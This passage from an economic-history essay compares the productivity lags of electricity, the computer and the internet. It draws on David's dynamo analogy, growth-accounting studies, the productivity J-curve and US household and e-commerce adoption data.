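David's account is hard to test factory by factory because the original census returns from manufacturers no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) therefore uses a separate set of records from North Carolina. Most other studies compare averages for industries or places.

Moser and Nicholas used patents instead and found, as discussed in the first section, that later inventors cited electrical patents relatively little. That finding is relevant to whether electricity counts as a general-purpose technology, but it does little to weaken David's account of factories, because a manufacturer could rearrange a plant around electric motors and raise its output without patenting anything.

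Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, question how much of America's growth came from electricity. They made new productivity estimates for 38 sectors from 1899 to 1941 that better account for workers' rising education. Total factor productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3 percent a year by their estimates, compared with 1.7 percent in the older figures that David used.

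Correcting for the quality of labour can't remove the surge in manufacturing growth. Changes in the education, age and sex of the workforce raised labour quality by at most 1.14 percent a year in any industry and period studied, while growth in manufacturing jumped by about five percentage points.

Bakker and colleagues attributed just under 40 percent of the growth in total factor productivity to four groups of "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and a group covering communication and entertainment. Large sectors such as farming, food and construction sometimes contributed a good deal as well.

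Growth accounting of this kind can miss the gains from rearranging factories, which David considered most important. Bakker and colleagues therefore tested, much as he had, whether total factor productivity accelerated more in industries where electric motors per hour of labour grew faster. They reject the view that such indirect gains from electricity drove the country's productivity growth, and instead credit American institutions that helped new firms and methods displace old ones. The economist Richard Langlois takes a similar view of the 1920s in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023).

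This weakens any claim that electricity was the main source of American growth before 1941, but it casts less doubt on David's dates. Bakker and colleagues cover the whole economy, of which manufacturing was only about a quarter, and they accept that electricity's impact peaked in the 1920s. They also advise caution about their own estimates of indirect gains, because economists have no agreed way to measure such gains.

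Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, challenge the idea that a factory needed decades to benefit from electricity. They used census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Counties near a hydroelectric plant had cheaper power because early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost. Industries also differed in how much power they used before electrification.

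The researchers compared the productivity of industries that used a lot of power with that of industries that used little, first within counties near a hydroelectric plant and then within counties farther away. If electricity raised productivity, the industries that used a lot of power should have gained more relative to the others in the nearby counties, where electricity was cheap. Nationwide progress in an industry, or a general advantage of a place, would not produce this pattern.

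Industries that used a lot of power had moved ahead of the others by 1900. By 1920, value added per worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use had grown about 10 percent faster, relative to one at the 25th percentile, in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries also used more capital and employed people in a wider range of occupations, so factories with cheap electricity evidently reorganised quickly.

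When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries only at the national level, they too found a long delay. They conclude that the gains came quickly in places with cheap power but slowly in the country as a whole. Most early factories had little to gain from electricity at the price they faced, much as Lancashire's mill owners had little to gain from the economical Cornish engine.

This supports David's point about the price of electricity and suggests that the time firms needed to learn mattered less. But these gains may not be the same kind as those of the 1920s. Fiszbein and colleagues measured output per worker, which also rises when workers get more equipment, and they had no data on whether factories used group or unit drive. Their 10 percent is a difference between industries, so it can't be compared directly with the 72 percent rise in output per hour across all manufacturing during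 the 1920s. The early gains could have come largely from cheap power and extra machines, and the larger gains from new factory layouts could have come later.

Growth accounting also suggests a late date for the country as a whole. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts applied the method he had used for steam to American electricity between 1899 and 1929. Fiszbein and colleagues cite his work as showing that electricity made a sizable contribution to total factor productivity only from 1920. The tests therefore do not change the national date, but they make it doubtful that an individual factory needed forty years.

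### The four dates

Michael Faraday made the first electric generator in 1831. According to *How They Won the Market*, in the online engineering history archive ETHW, electric drives went on sale in the middle of the century, but industry had little obvious need for them while steam was cheaper. David counts from the first power stations, which let factories buy electricity. The 49-year average lag that cross-country studies give for electricity differs from the lag counted from either starting point because it ends when the technology arrives in a country.

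By 1919, electric motors supplied more than half of the power for factory machinery, which is what majority use means here. The share of homes with electric lighting reached half in the 1920s.

Annual productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.2 to 5.3 percent, enough to show in national figures. Because manufacturing was about a quarter of the private economy, this rise would have added roughly 1.3 percentage points to growth in the whole private economy, though electricity caused only part of it. Where hydroelectric power was cheap, the first measurable gains came by 1900, about twenty years after the first power stations.

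| | Counting from Faraday | Counting from the first power stations |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1831 | 1881 |
| First commercial use | mid-1800s | 1882 |
| Majority use | by 1919 | by 1919 |
| Productivity effect | 1919–1929 | 1919–1929 |
| Lag from invention to the start of the productivity effect | about 90 years | about 40 years |

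## The computer and the productivity paradox

Electronic computers began as calculating machines for war. The American government paid for one of the first, ENIAC, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and engineers had it running by the end of 1945. Customers could buy computers from 1951, but for another two decades a computer was usually a large machine in an air-conditioned room with its own technical staff. Around 1970 Intel fitted a whole processor onto one chip, at first for a calculator. This microprocessor made the personal computer possible, and in the 1980s firms began putting computers on office workers' desks.

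David reports that American total factor productivity rose by 1.45 percent a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. In July 1987 Robert Solow, the economist who pioneered growth accounting, wrote in a book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

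Early research seemed to support him. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) cites an estimate that American service firms increased their computer investment per office worker by several hundred percent from the late 1970s to the late 1980s, with no clear rise in output per worker. In manufacturing, computers and similar equipment appeared to return less than they cost.

### Four explanations

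Perhaps there were simply too few computers to matter. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, had argued this since 1994, and their calculation works like the one for early steam engines. From 1991 to 1995 the stock of computer hardware grew by 17.5 percent a year, but hardware earned only 1.4 percent of business income:

0.014 × 17.5 = 0.245 percentage points a year

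Oliner and Sichel wrote that anyone who expected more than a small contribution from computers had "unrealistic expectations". But David pointed out that a small contribution doesn't explain why productivity growth had collapsed, and Oliner and Sichel did not try to explain that.

A second explanation was that the statistics were wrong. Statisticians adjust spending for inflation to measure output, so if they overstate inflation, they understate growth. In 1996 a commission appointed by the US Senate concluded that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. David tested how much this could explain by adding 0.6 to 1.1 points to productivity growth after 1966 and nothing to growth before. Even this one-sided correction left 0.3 to 0.8 points of the 1.4-point slowdown unexplained.

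The economy had also shifted towards services such as finance, whose output is hard to measure, but that shift accounted for at most about 12 percent of the slowdown in labour productivity. David thought new products were a more promising explanation. Statisticians add them to price indexes late, so the indexes miss much of the fall in their prices. By a rough estimate, new products rose from 9 to 46 percent of the goods in American supermarkets between 1975 and 1992. Computers had made it cheaper to launch and track so many products, so they may have made their own effect on productivity harder to measure.

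Firms also wasted some of the money. Support, training and upkeep could bring the total cost of a personal computer to ten times its purchase price, and faster chips did little to reduce those costs. Companies replaced single-purpose machines, such as word processors, with general-purpose computers, then used many of the new computers as terminals for their old mainframes. Someone writing a business letter now had to deal with style sheets, file servers and backup copies.

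David's own explanation was that firms were slow to reorganise. They were adding computers to offices organised around paper, much as factory owners had attached electric motors to their old shafts. He thought the four explanations were compatible, arguing that a new general-purpose technology should be expected to bring measurement errors, inflated hopes and a long period of learning at the same time.

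### The surge of 1995 to 2004

Growth picked up in the middle of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel divided the growth of labour productivity in American business, excluding farming, among its sources. The figures are in percentage points a year:

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| *of which:* more information technology per hour worked | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
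| more of other capital per hour worked | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| better-qualified workers | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| total factor productivity in making computers and their chips | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| total factor productivity in the rest of business | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.78 |

Labour productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 1990s. The use of information technology (computers, software and communication equipment) accounted for 0.46 points of the increase and more efficient production of computers for 0.26, together about two-thirds. A table from the San Francisco Fed (2001) also counts the production of chips for other uses, which raises the share to nearly four-fifths.

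Computers contributed more to growth in the late 1990s because firms were buying them faster and because they had become a larger part of the economy. From 1974 to 1990, the stock of hardware grew by 31 percent a year but accounted for only 1 percent of business income, so it added 0.28 percentage points to annual output growth. From 1996 to 1999, it grew by 36 percent a year, accounted for 1.8 percent of income, and added 0.62 points.

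Oliner and Sichel couldn't directly observe what computers earn, so they inferred it by assuming that all types of capital earn the same return after costs, about 4 percent in 1997. A personal computer lost about 30 percent of its value a year to depreciation and another 34 percent to falling prices. To be worth buying, it had to bring in 68 percent of its value each year, enough to cover those losses and earn the 4 percent return.

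This assumption makes growth accounting a poor test of whether firms wasted their money. An economist using the method credits a useless computer with the same 68 percent, and the loss appears as lower total factor productivity. But total factor productivity outside computer-making grew about twice as fast in the late 1990s as before, so firms were probably not wasting more and more on computers. This does not show that computers caused the improvement.

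Other economists' estimates of how much hardware use added to annual growth in the late 1990s ranged from 0.36 percentage points (Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh) to 0.82 (Karl Whelan). Robert Gordon attributed the whole acceleration in the underlying trend to the production of computers and none of it to their use. After the government revised its data, he raised his estimate of the acceleration from 0.3 to 0.5 points a year, so other causes could explain some of it.

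Gordon's point about concentration is still persuasive. Companies that made computers and the chips inside them produced only about 2 percent of business output but generated nearly two-fifths of the growth in total factor productivity. The productivity surge from electrification in the 1920s was spread much more broadly.

*Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) found that information technology played a smaller role in the surge after 2000, when firms under pressure to restore profits restructured and cut costs. The surge ended around 2004, before the financial crisis. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) put labour productivity growth at just over 1.5 percent a year from 2004 to 2012. Information technology contributed 0.64 percentage points of this, slightly less than it had from 1974 to 1995. Part of the decline came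 from the production of computers and chips, much of which had moved abroad.

Few people expected the slowdown. Around 2007, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year for the next decade. The slowdown was also international. Syverson (2022), in slides on *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, describes the computer age as the only burst of American productivity growth since the 1970s.

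### David's forecast and the result

In his 1990 paper on the dynamo and the computer, quoted in Faster, Please, David wrote that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from Edison's lamp (1879) and first power stations (1881) as his own readers were from Intel's first memory chip (1969) and microprocessor (1970). Electricity's productivity surge began 38 years after those first power stations. If computers had followed the same schedule, their surge would have begun shortly before 2010.

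| | Electricity | Computers on electricity's schedule | Computers in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1881 | 1970 | 1970 |
| Surge begins | 1919 | 2008 | about 1995 |
| Surge ends | 1929 | 2018 | about 2004 |

The comparison was right on the most important point, that computers would produce a surge in productivity, which many economists in 1990 doubted. The surge also lasted about as long as the electrical one. But it started 13 years before the comparison implied it would, and was over four years before that date. It was smaller, too. Growth of total factor productivity in American business rose by 0.68 percentage points in the late 1990s, about half of what manufacturing alone had added to the private economy's growth in the 1920s.

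David denied that he had made a forecast. In 2000 he wrote that the history of electricity could show only that in 1990 it was perhaps "still too soon to be disappointed" with computers, not how fast they would spread. That is a fair reading of his argument, but other people do use the history of electricity to forecast a forty-year wait. David was also slow to recognise the surge. In January 2000, about four years after it began, he still thought it was too early to tell whether it would last.

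The timing also conflicts with his rule that the largest gains come after a technology passes the halfway mark in its spread. He measured the spread of computers by their share of the services that firms get from all their equipment. That share was 0.56 percent in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 18.4 percent in 1992, and he extrapolated that it reached just under 38 percent in 1997. The surge began well before computers reached the halfway mark. One likely reason is that about a quarter of the acceleration came from making computers more efficiently, which did not require offices to reorganise.

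Computers also spread faster than electricity. The economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison because the price of computing was falling much more quickly than the price of electricity ever had. David replied that once software was included, the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, close to electricity's average of 7 percent from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought the 7.9 percent figure was too low.

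David acknowledged that computers took only 18 years to go from about 0.5 to 38 percent on his measure, while electric motors had taken 25 years to make the same climb in factories. He preferred to compare computers with the motors on the factory floor, whose share had grown by 26.2 percent a year, almost exactly the rate for computers. The outcome fits the simpler comparison better. Shortening electricity's 38-year lag by the ratio of 18 to 25 gives 27 years, which puts the start of the surge in 1997, though such a match is easy to find afterwards.

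The accuracy of the 38-year rule also depends on which machine counts as the invention. Counting from ENIAC puts the surge in 1983, which is 12 years too early, and Solow still saw no sign of it four years later. Counting from a later machine can put it 13 years too late.

### What firms had to change

Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a large maker of medical products, under the pseudonym MacroMed, that bought computer-controlled machines to offer more variety. It also stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines themselves. The results were disappointing at first. One conscientious worker explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to switch products. That had been good advice for the old equipment, but it defeated the purpose of the new machines and filled the factory with half-finished goods.

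Management eventually moved the new equipment to a separate site, which it staffed with young employees who had few old habits. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Competitors could buy similar machines but would have had to work out for themselves how to use them.

The hospital supplier Baxter had a smoother start. It spent $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically, plus about $3 million a year to run it, and saved $10 to $15 million a year, so the system paid for itself in two and a half to four and a half years. Baxter then used the data to take over more of the hospitals' supply work, such as designing stockrooms and refilling them automatically. Its managers believed the extra sales were worth even more than the savings.

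Statistical studies of firms found benefits from computers before those benefits appeared in the national figures. *Computers and Growth* used data on 367 large American firms from 1988 to 1992 and found that computers earned unusually high returns. Some of the excess return only offset depreciation, because computers lose value so quickly that they have to earn a lot each year to cover their cost. But the finding was hard to reconcile with the idea that firms were mostly wasting their money.

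In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 to see whether those that added more computers had faster productivity growth. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as expected from a normal return on the investment, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much.

The explanation in *Computing Productivity* is that firms also made large, slow investments in new ways of working, which paid off along with the computers. Related research by Brynjolfsson and Hitt supports this. Firms that combined computers with decentralised decision-making were about 5 percent more productive than firms that had neither, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Beyond the productivity paradox*. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than before.

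None of this evidence comes from an experiment. Well-managed firms may buy more computers, decentralise and grow faster without any of these causing the others. Errors in the data could also explain part of the difference between the one-year and seven-year results, because they distort small yearly changes more than larger changes over seven years. The MacroMed case makes the causal explanation more believable, but it covers only one company.

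If the explanation is right, a firm needed roughly five to seven years to get the full benefit of its computers, much less than the lag in the national figures. The rest of the lag was the time computers took to become cheap and useful enough for most firms to buy many of them, much as factories far from cheap hydroelectric power had waited for the price of electricity to fall.

### The productivity J-curve

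Redesigning work and retraining staff are investments, since a firm gives up some output now to produce more later. National accounts count a new machine as output in the year it is made, but they leave out most of the redesign and retraining that accompany it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this omission distorts measured productivity.

Let Y be measured output, U the complementary investment that nobody counts, and R the yearly yield of the uncounted capital that earlier investment has built up. Δ stands for the change from one year to the next. A complete account of growth would be:

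ΔY + ΔU = contribution of labour and counted capital + ΔR + true productivity gain

Statisticians do not see U or R, so they count whatever labour and counted capital leave unexplained as a productivity gain. Rearranging the equation shows what that remainder contains:

measured productivity gain = true productivity gain + ΔR − ΔU

Dividing each term by output turns the gains into growth rates. When a new technology arrives, firms increase their complementary investment before it yields much, so ΔU is larger than ΔR and measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off or falls while its yield is still rising, and measured growth is too high. Once both stop changing, measured growth is correct again. A plot of measured productivity over time therefore dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

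A made-up firm shows the effect. It produces $100 million of output a year, and its staff and equipment stay the same throughout. For four years its employees spend part of their time redesigning their work around software the firm already owns. Each dollar of output they give up for this yields 20 cents of extra output in every later year. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Year | Complementary investment (U) | Yield of earlier investment (R) | Measured output (Y) | Measured productivity growth |
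|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 96.0 | −4.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 92.8 | −3.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.4 | 94.4 | +1.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 100.0 | +5.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 4.8 | 104.8 | +4.8% |
| 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 104.8 | 0% |

In year 2 the firm appears to have lost more than 7 percent of its productivity, but it is producing $92.8 million of goods and $8 million of redesign. The total is $100.8 million, and the extra $0.8 million comes from the redesign it did in year 1. Its true productivity never changes. The slump and the boom appear only because the accounts leave out the redesign.

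To apply this to the American economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to estimate an investment that nobody records, so they inferred it from share prices. An earlier study had found that each dollar of a company's computer capital was associated with about $12 of stock-market value. If investors value companies correctly, most of the difference must be the value of assets missing from the books, such as trained staff and better procedures. For their main calculation in 2018, they assumed a value of $10 for each dollar of software or hardware.

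In the revised abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The 15.9 percent estimate also appears in the version published in 2021. If both estimates are right, official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year from 2005 through 2017.

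The estimates explain less of the Solow paradox than one might expect. In the 2018 draft, the gap between official and corrected productivity becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. Investment in software then kept accelerating, so the official figures understated growth during the surge as well. By these estimates, the surge was not the late part of the J-curve, where official figures overstate growth. Correcting the figures makes the surge larger and the slowdown after 2004 steeper. The model may correctly describe how complementary investment distorts the statistics, but it does not explain why growth picked up in 1995 or slowed in 2004.

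Research spending also seems to create uncounted assets, since each dollar of it is associated with two to three dollars of market value. But firms have increased research spending at a fairly steady pace for decades, so the errors from leaving out the investment and from leaving out its yield nearly cancel out. Even large uncounted investment produces a J-curve only if its growth speeds up or slows down.

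The size of the correction is very uncertain. The $12 estimate has a standard error of about $4, so the data are compatible with anything from about $4 to $20. At $4, the uncounted part would be $3 per dollar instead of the $9 in the main calculation, and the correction would shrink to about a third. Share prices can also be high because of a bubble or little competition, neither of which is an investment in better ways of working.

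In an earlier model of this kind, Michael Kiley estimated that installing computers was so disruptive that hardware lowered annual growth by 0.27 percentage points from 1985 to 1998, and that the benefits would appear once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel further objected that old computer systems also need a great deal of training and support. If those costs never go away, they are running expenses, and a firm cannot expect a later reward from paying them.

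The surge does not look much like a delayed reward for investment across the whole economy, because it lasted only about nine years and a small group of manufacturers produced a large part of it. The J-curve is also hard to use for predicting a boom, because productivity figures are weak both in its early years and when a technology is not much use. Telling the two cases apart requires separate evidence of complementary investment.

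### The four dates

ENIAC is a reasonable starting point for the computer, and the microprocessor is a reasonable one for the cheap computers that most firms eventually bought. About half of American workers used a computer at work by the late 1990s, and about half of households owned one by 2000. The productivity effect arrived at nearly the same time as majority use.

| | Counting from ENIAC | Counting from the microprocessor |
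|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1945 | about 1970 |
| First commercial use | 1951 | 1971 |
| Majority use | late 1990s | late 1990s |
| Productivity effect | about 1995–2004 | about 1995–2004 |
| Lag from invention to the start of the productivity effect | about 50 years | about 25 years |

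## The internet

The internet connected computers that many firms and households already owned, which helped it spread faster than the computer had. Six years after it opened fully to business, about half of American homes used it. Commerce changed much more slowly. Online orders took more than eighteen years to grow from 1 to 10 percent of American retail sales.

### Four possible starting dates

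The internet began with ARPANET, a network funded by the American defence department's research agency. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues (1997), who helped build it, describe its development in *Brief History of the Internet*. Engineers connected the first computer, in Los Angeles, in September 1969, and three more by the end of the year. Email followed in 1972 and was the network's largest use for more than a decade.

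In 1973 Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf began designing TCP/IP, a set of rules that let separately built networks exchange data without internal changes. ARPANET switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, according to History Skills' *The history of the internet*. That date is a reasonable starting point for the internet if it is defined as a network of networks.

The internet was still mainly a tool for researchers when Tim Berners-Lee, a British scientist at the European physics laboratory CERN, proposed the World Wide Web in 1989. CERN's *A short history of the Web* dates the first working server and browser to the end of 1990 and the public announcement to August 1991. One early browser ran only on an uncommon make of computer, and the other was hard to use. In 1993 an American research centre released Mosaic, an easier browser that soon ran on ordinary PCs and Macintoshes. That year CERN also let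 anyone use the Web's code royalty-free. By the end of 1994 the Web had 10 million users.

Business use also depended on a change in the rules. The National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government agency, created a network for universities in 1985, and its backbone carried much of the internet's long-distance traffic. In March 1991 NSF began to admit companies' research arms, but only for open scholarly work, according to Living Internet's *NSFNET*. Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), a history by the backbone's operator, describes a gradual handover to commercial carriers from 1992. NSF (1995) announced that it had shut the backbone down on 30 April 1995. Kende's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (2015) counts 16 million internet users in 1995.

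Each of these events gives a different lag, in years:

| Clock starts | To half of American homes online (2001) | To 10 percent of retail sales online (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET (1969) | 32 | 50 |
| Switch to TCP/IP (1983) | 18 | 36 |
| World Wide Web (1991) | 10 | 28 |
| Commercial opening (1995) | 6 | 24 |

The first date is suitable for measuring how long a laboratory network takes to reach the public. The last is suitable for measuring how fast people adapt to a technology once they can freely buy it, and it is closest to David's starting point for electricity, the first power stations. Cross-country studies put the internet's adoption lag at just six years, but they measure only the time until it arrived in a country.

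### Homes and workplaces go online

The US Census Bureau began asking households about computers in 1984 and about the internet in 1997. *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (File 2013) reports the results up to 2011, and Infoplease's *U.S. Households with Computers and Internet Use, 1984–2014* adds the later ones.

| Year | Households with a computer | Households using the internet at home |
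|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | – |
| 1989 | 15.0% | – |
| 1993 | 22.9% | – |
| 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% |
| 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| 2001 | 56.3% | 50.4% |
| 2003 | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| 2007 | 69.7% (estimate) | 61.7% |
| 2011 | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| 2014 | 85.1% | 79.9% |

File names 2003 as the first year in which more than half of households were online, presumably because the earlier estimate of 50.4 percent came from a sample survey and was too close to half to establish a majority.

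The share of American households using the internet at home rose from 18 percent in 1997 to 50 percent in 2001. Home computers had taken about nine years to make the same gain. Electric light had required new wires to every house, but the internet could use the telephone lines that almost every American home already had. A family with a computer needed only a modem and a subscription. In 1997, about half of the households with a computer used the internet at home. By 2001, nine-tenths did, so from then on the internet could spread little faster than computers did.

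Some groups reached the halfway mark much later than others. By 2000, 66 percent of households headed by a college graduate were online. Households headed by someone with only a high school diploma passed half between 2007 and 2009. Only 37 percent of households headed by someone who had not finished high school were online in 2011.

Large workplaces connected faster than homes. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) used a commercial survey of 86,879 American workplaces with at least 100 employees to estimate internet use at the end of 2000. *City or Country* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2004), a later summary, reported that 88.6 percent of such workplaces had basic uses, such as email and browsing, and 12.6 percent had advanced uses that changed how the business operated, such as taking orders online or linking its internal systems. Including smaller workplaces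 would probably lower both numbers.

Unlike email, which works in much the same way at every company, an online ordering system has to match a firm's own stock records, prices and customers, and someone has to keep it secure. Firms usually also had to change their procedures, and many needed outside specialists, who were easier to find in big cities. Workplaces in urban areas of more than a million people were one and a half times as likely to use the internet in advanced ways as those in areas of under 250,000, though much of the gap arose because different industries cluster in different places.

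### Online shopping

Official figures for online retail sales begin in the last quarter of 1999. The shares below, except the last, are from FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, which reproduces the Census Bureau's series as it stood in May 2026.

| Quarter | Online share of American retail sales |
|---|---|
| 4th, 1999 | 0.6% |
| 3rd, 2000 | 1.0% |
| 1st, 2004 | 2.0% |
| 3rd, 2009 | 4.1% |
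| 3rd, 2016 | 8.0% |
| 1st, 2019 | 10.0% |
| 1st, 2020 | 11.9% |
| 2nd, 2020 | 16.3% |
| 2nd, 2022 | 14.2% |
| 1st, 2026 | 16.9% |
| 3rd, 2026 | 17.9% (revised series) |

The rise from 1 to 10 percent took 18.5 years, from the third quarter of 2000 to the first quarter of 2019. The first doubling took 3.5 years, the second 5.5, and the third 7.

*Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the latest figure, taken from the U.S. Census Bureau's November release. It is not quite comparable with the other figures because the bureau has revised the series. In August, the bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) put the second-quarter share at 17.1 percent. Nordqvist reports that online sales grew by 1.6 percent in the third quarter and all retail sales by 1.1 percent, which implies a revised second-quarter share of about 17.8 percent. Nearly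 all of the apparent jump therefore comes from the revision. His annual growth rates imply that the revision also added about 0.7 points to the share for late 2025. If it added as much to the 2018 figures, the climb from 1 to 10 percent took 17.5 years.

Online sales are still gaining. They accounted for almost a third of the increase in US retail spending over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

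The series covers only part of online commerce. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) defines an online sale as one where the buyer places the order or agrees the price online, even if they pay offline. The series leaves out travel services, financial brokers and ticket agencies, which don't count as retailers. Total retail sales include cars and petrol, which few people order online.

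For that reason, the share may level off far below 100 percent. It took 18.5 years to rise from 1 to 10 percent. If it had kept following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, it would have reached about 23 percent by the third quarter of 2026. The actual share was five points lower, even after a pandemic that closed many shops.

### Why shopping took longer than connecting

A website could show goods to millions of people long before its owner could sell to them easily. According to CERN, the Web still needed security and tools for commerce at the end of 1994. Customers had to send card numbers to sellers they had never met and buy things they could not inspect. The legal standing of electronic contracts was also uncertain until 2000, when Congress gave electronic signatures the same standing as those on paper.

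Delivery was a bigger job, because retailers had designed their warehouses to send large loads to shops, where customers picked out items and carried them home. An online seller has to pick, pack and deliver each order itself, and handle returns. Chains that had already paid for working shops also had little reason to replace them quickly, much like the owners of serviceable steam-powered factories.

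In the spring of 2020, the online share rose by 4.4 percentage points in a single quarter, about as much as in the previous four years. Part of the rise came from lost sales at closed shops, but sellers also handled many extra orders, so a lack of warehouses or payment systems can't have been the main obstacle by then. Two years later the share had dropped by about two points, so many people evidently still preferred shops for some purchases.

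### The forecasts of the late 1990s

Robin Hanson recalls in Overcoming Bias that enthusiasts in the dot-com boom expected a "new economy" to overturn the old rules and soon bring large changes. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian disagreed in *Information Rules*, published just before the crash of 2000, and argued that established economic principles explained much of what was happening. Others expected firms to need decades to reorganise, as they had with earlier general-purpose technologies. Hanson considers these economists "basically right" and expects AI to follow the same course.

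He gives no figures, but the retail data support his view. Online sales were 1 percent of retail sales when the boom ended and did not reach 10 percent until 24 years after the internet opened to commercial use. The gap between basic and advanced use in workplaces also fits the economists' explanation, since the uses that required reorganisation were rare.

Internet access spread faster than the forecast of decades implies. Most Americans were online within ten years of 1995, and Forman and colleagues called business adoption "quite remarkable for such a young technology". The dot-com crash then misled people into underestimating the internet's growth. While technology stocks collapsed, the proportion of homes online rose from 41.5 percent in 2000 to 54.7 percent in 2003, and the online share of retail sales nearly doubled.

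Predictions about geography had a mixed record too. Some forecasters thought the internet would make distance unimportant and favour rural areas, while others expected cities to lead. Forman and colleagues compared workplaces of similar size in the same industries and found that rural ones were slightly more likely than those in larger urban areas to have basic internet access, but slightly less likely to use it in advanced ways.

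Evidence that the internet raised growth almost at once would be a stronger objection to Hanson, but the economist Diane Coyle's (2026) estimate is too high for broadband alone. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, she writes that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. That is about the same as the acceleration of labour productivity that Oliner and Sichel measured, and they credited about two-thirds of it to making and using information technology of all kinds. Most homes that were online in those years still used slow dial-up connections.

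### Whose productivity effect?

The internet's commercial opening in 1995 coincided with the start of the productivity surge of 1995 to 2004, which makes the two easy to link, but the internet's contribution is very hard to separate from that of computers. Growth accounting counts a server bought to take orders online as investment in computers. Forman and colleagues note that much of the investment boom of those years went into equipment and software for the internet. Firms needed computers to use the internet and would have bought fewer of them without it.

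Online shopping, at least, was too small to explain much. Suppose that an online sale cost the seller a fifth less than a sale in a shop, which is probably generous. The online share rose from 0.6 to 2.2 percent between the end of 1999 and the end of 2004, or 0.32 points a year. David's formula for factories then gives roughly:

0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 percentage points a year

That gain is in retail productivity, and the gain for the whole economy would be even smaller. Any large effect the internet had in those years came from communication within and between firms or from producing equipment.

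Comparing firms with and without the internet does not help much either, because by the end of 2000 nearly nine in ten large workplaces were connected, and the rest were probably unusual in other ways. Advanced use varied more, and CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012) describes research by Greenstein and others that looked for its effect on local pay. Advanced business use was associated with growth in wages and employment in only 163 of about 3,000 American counties. All 163 had more than 150,000 people and had ranked in the top quarter for income and education before 1995. Wages there rose by 28 percent from 1995 to 2000, against 20 percent elsewhere. The internet may have helped these counties most because they had the skills to use it, but their wages might have grown faster even without it.

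Users pay nothing for many online services, so national output includes little of their value. Greenstein writes in *Digital Infrastructure* that economists have concentrated on the visible parts of the digital economy and neglected the underlying infrastructure, where important productivity advances began.

### The four dates

Companies first used the internet commercially in the early 1990s. By the end of 1994, 2,000 of the Web's 10,000 servers were commercial. Majority use means more than half of American households used the internet at home. The only productivity surge in the national figures that could reflect the internet's effect is one it shared with the computer, so the lags in the last row are minimums.

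| | Counting from ARPANET | Counting from the World Wide Web |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1969 | about 1991 |
| First commercial use | early 1990s | early 1990s |
| Majority use | 2001–2003 | 2001–2003 |
| Productivity effect | no separate date; perhaps part of the 1995–2004 surge | no separate date; perhaps part of the 1995–2004 surge |
| Lag from invention to the start of the productivity effect | at least 26 years | at least 4 years |

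## Adoption lags measured across many technologies

Steam, electricity, the computer and the internet are only four cases, but economists have estimated adoption lags for dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries. The averages of 41 to 45 years come from these studies, which measure only the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. A technology can arrive decades before most people use it.

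### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

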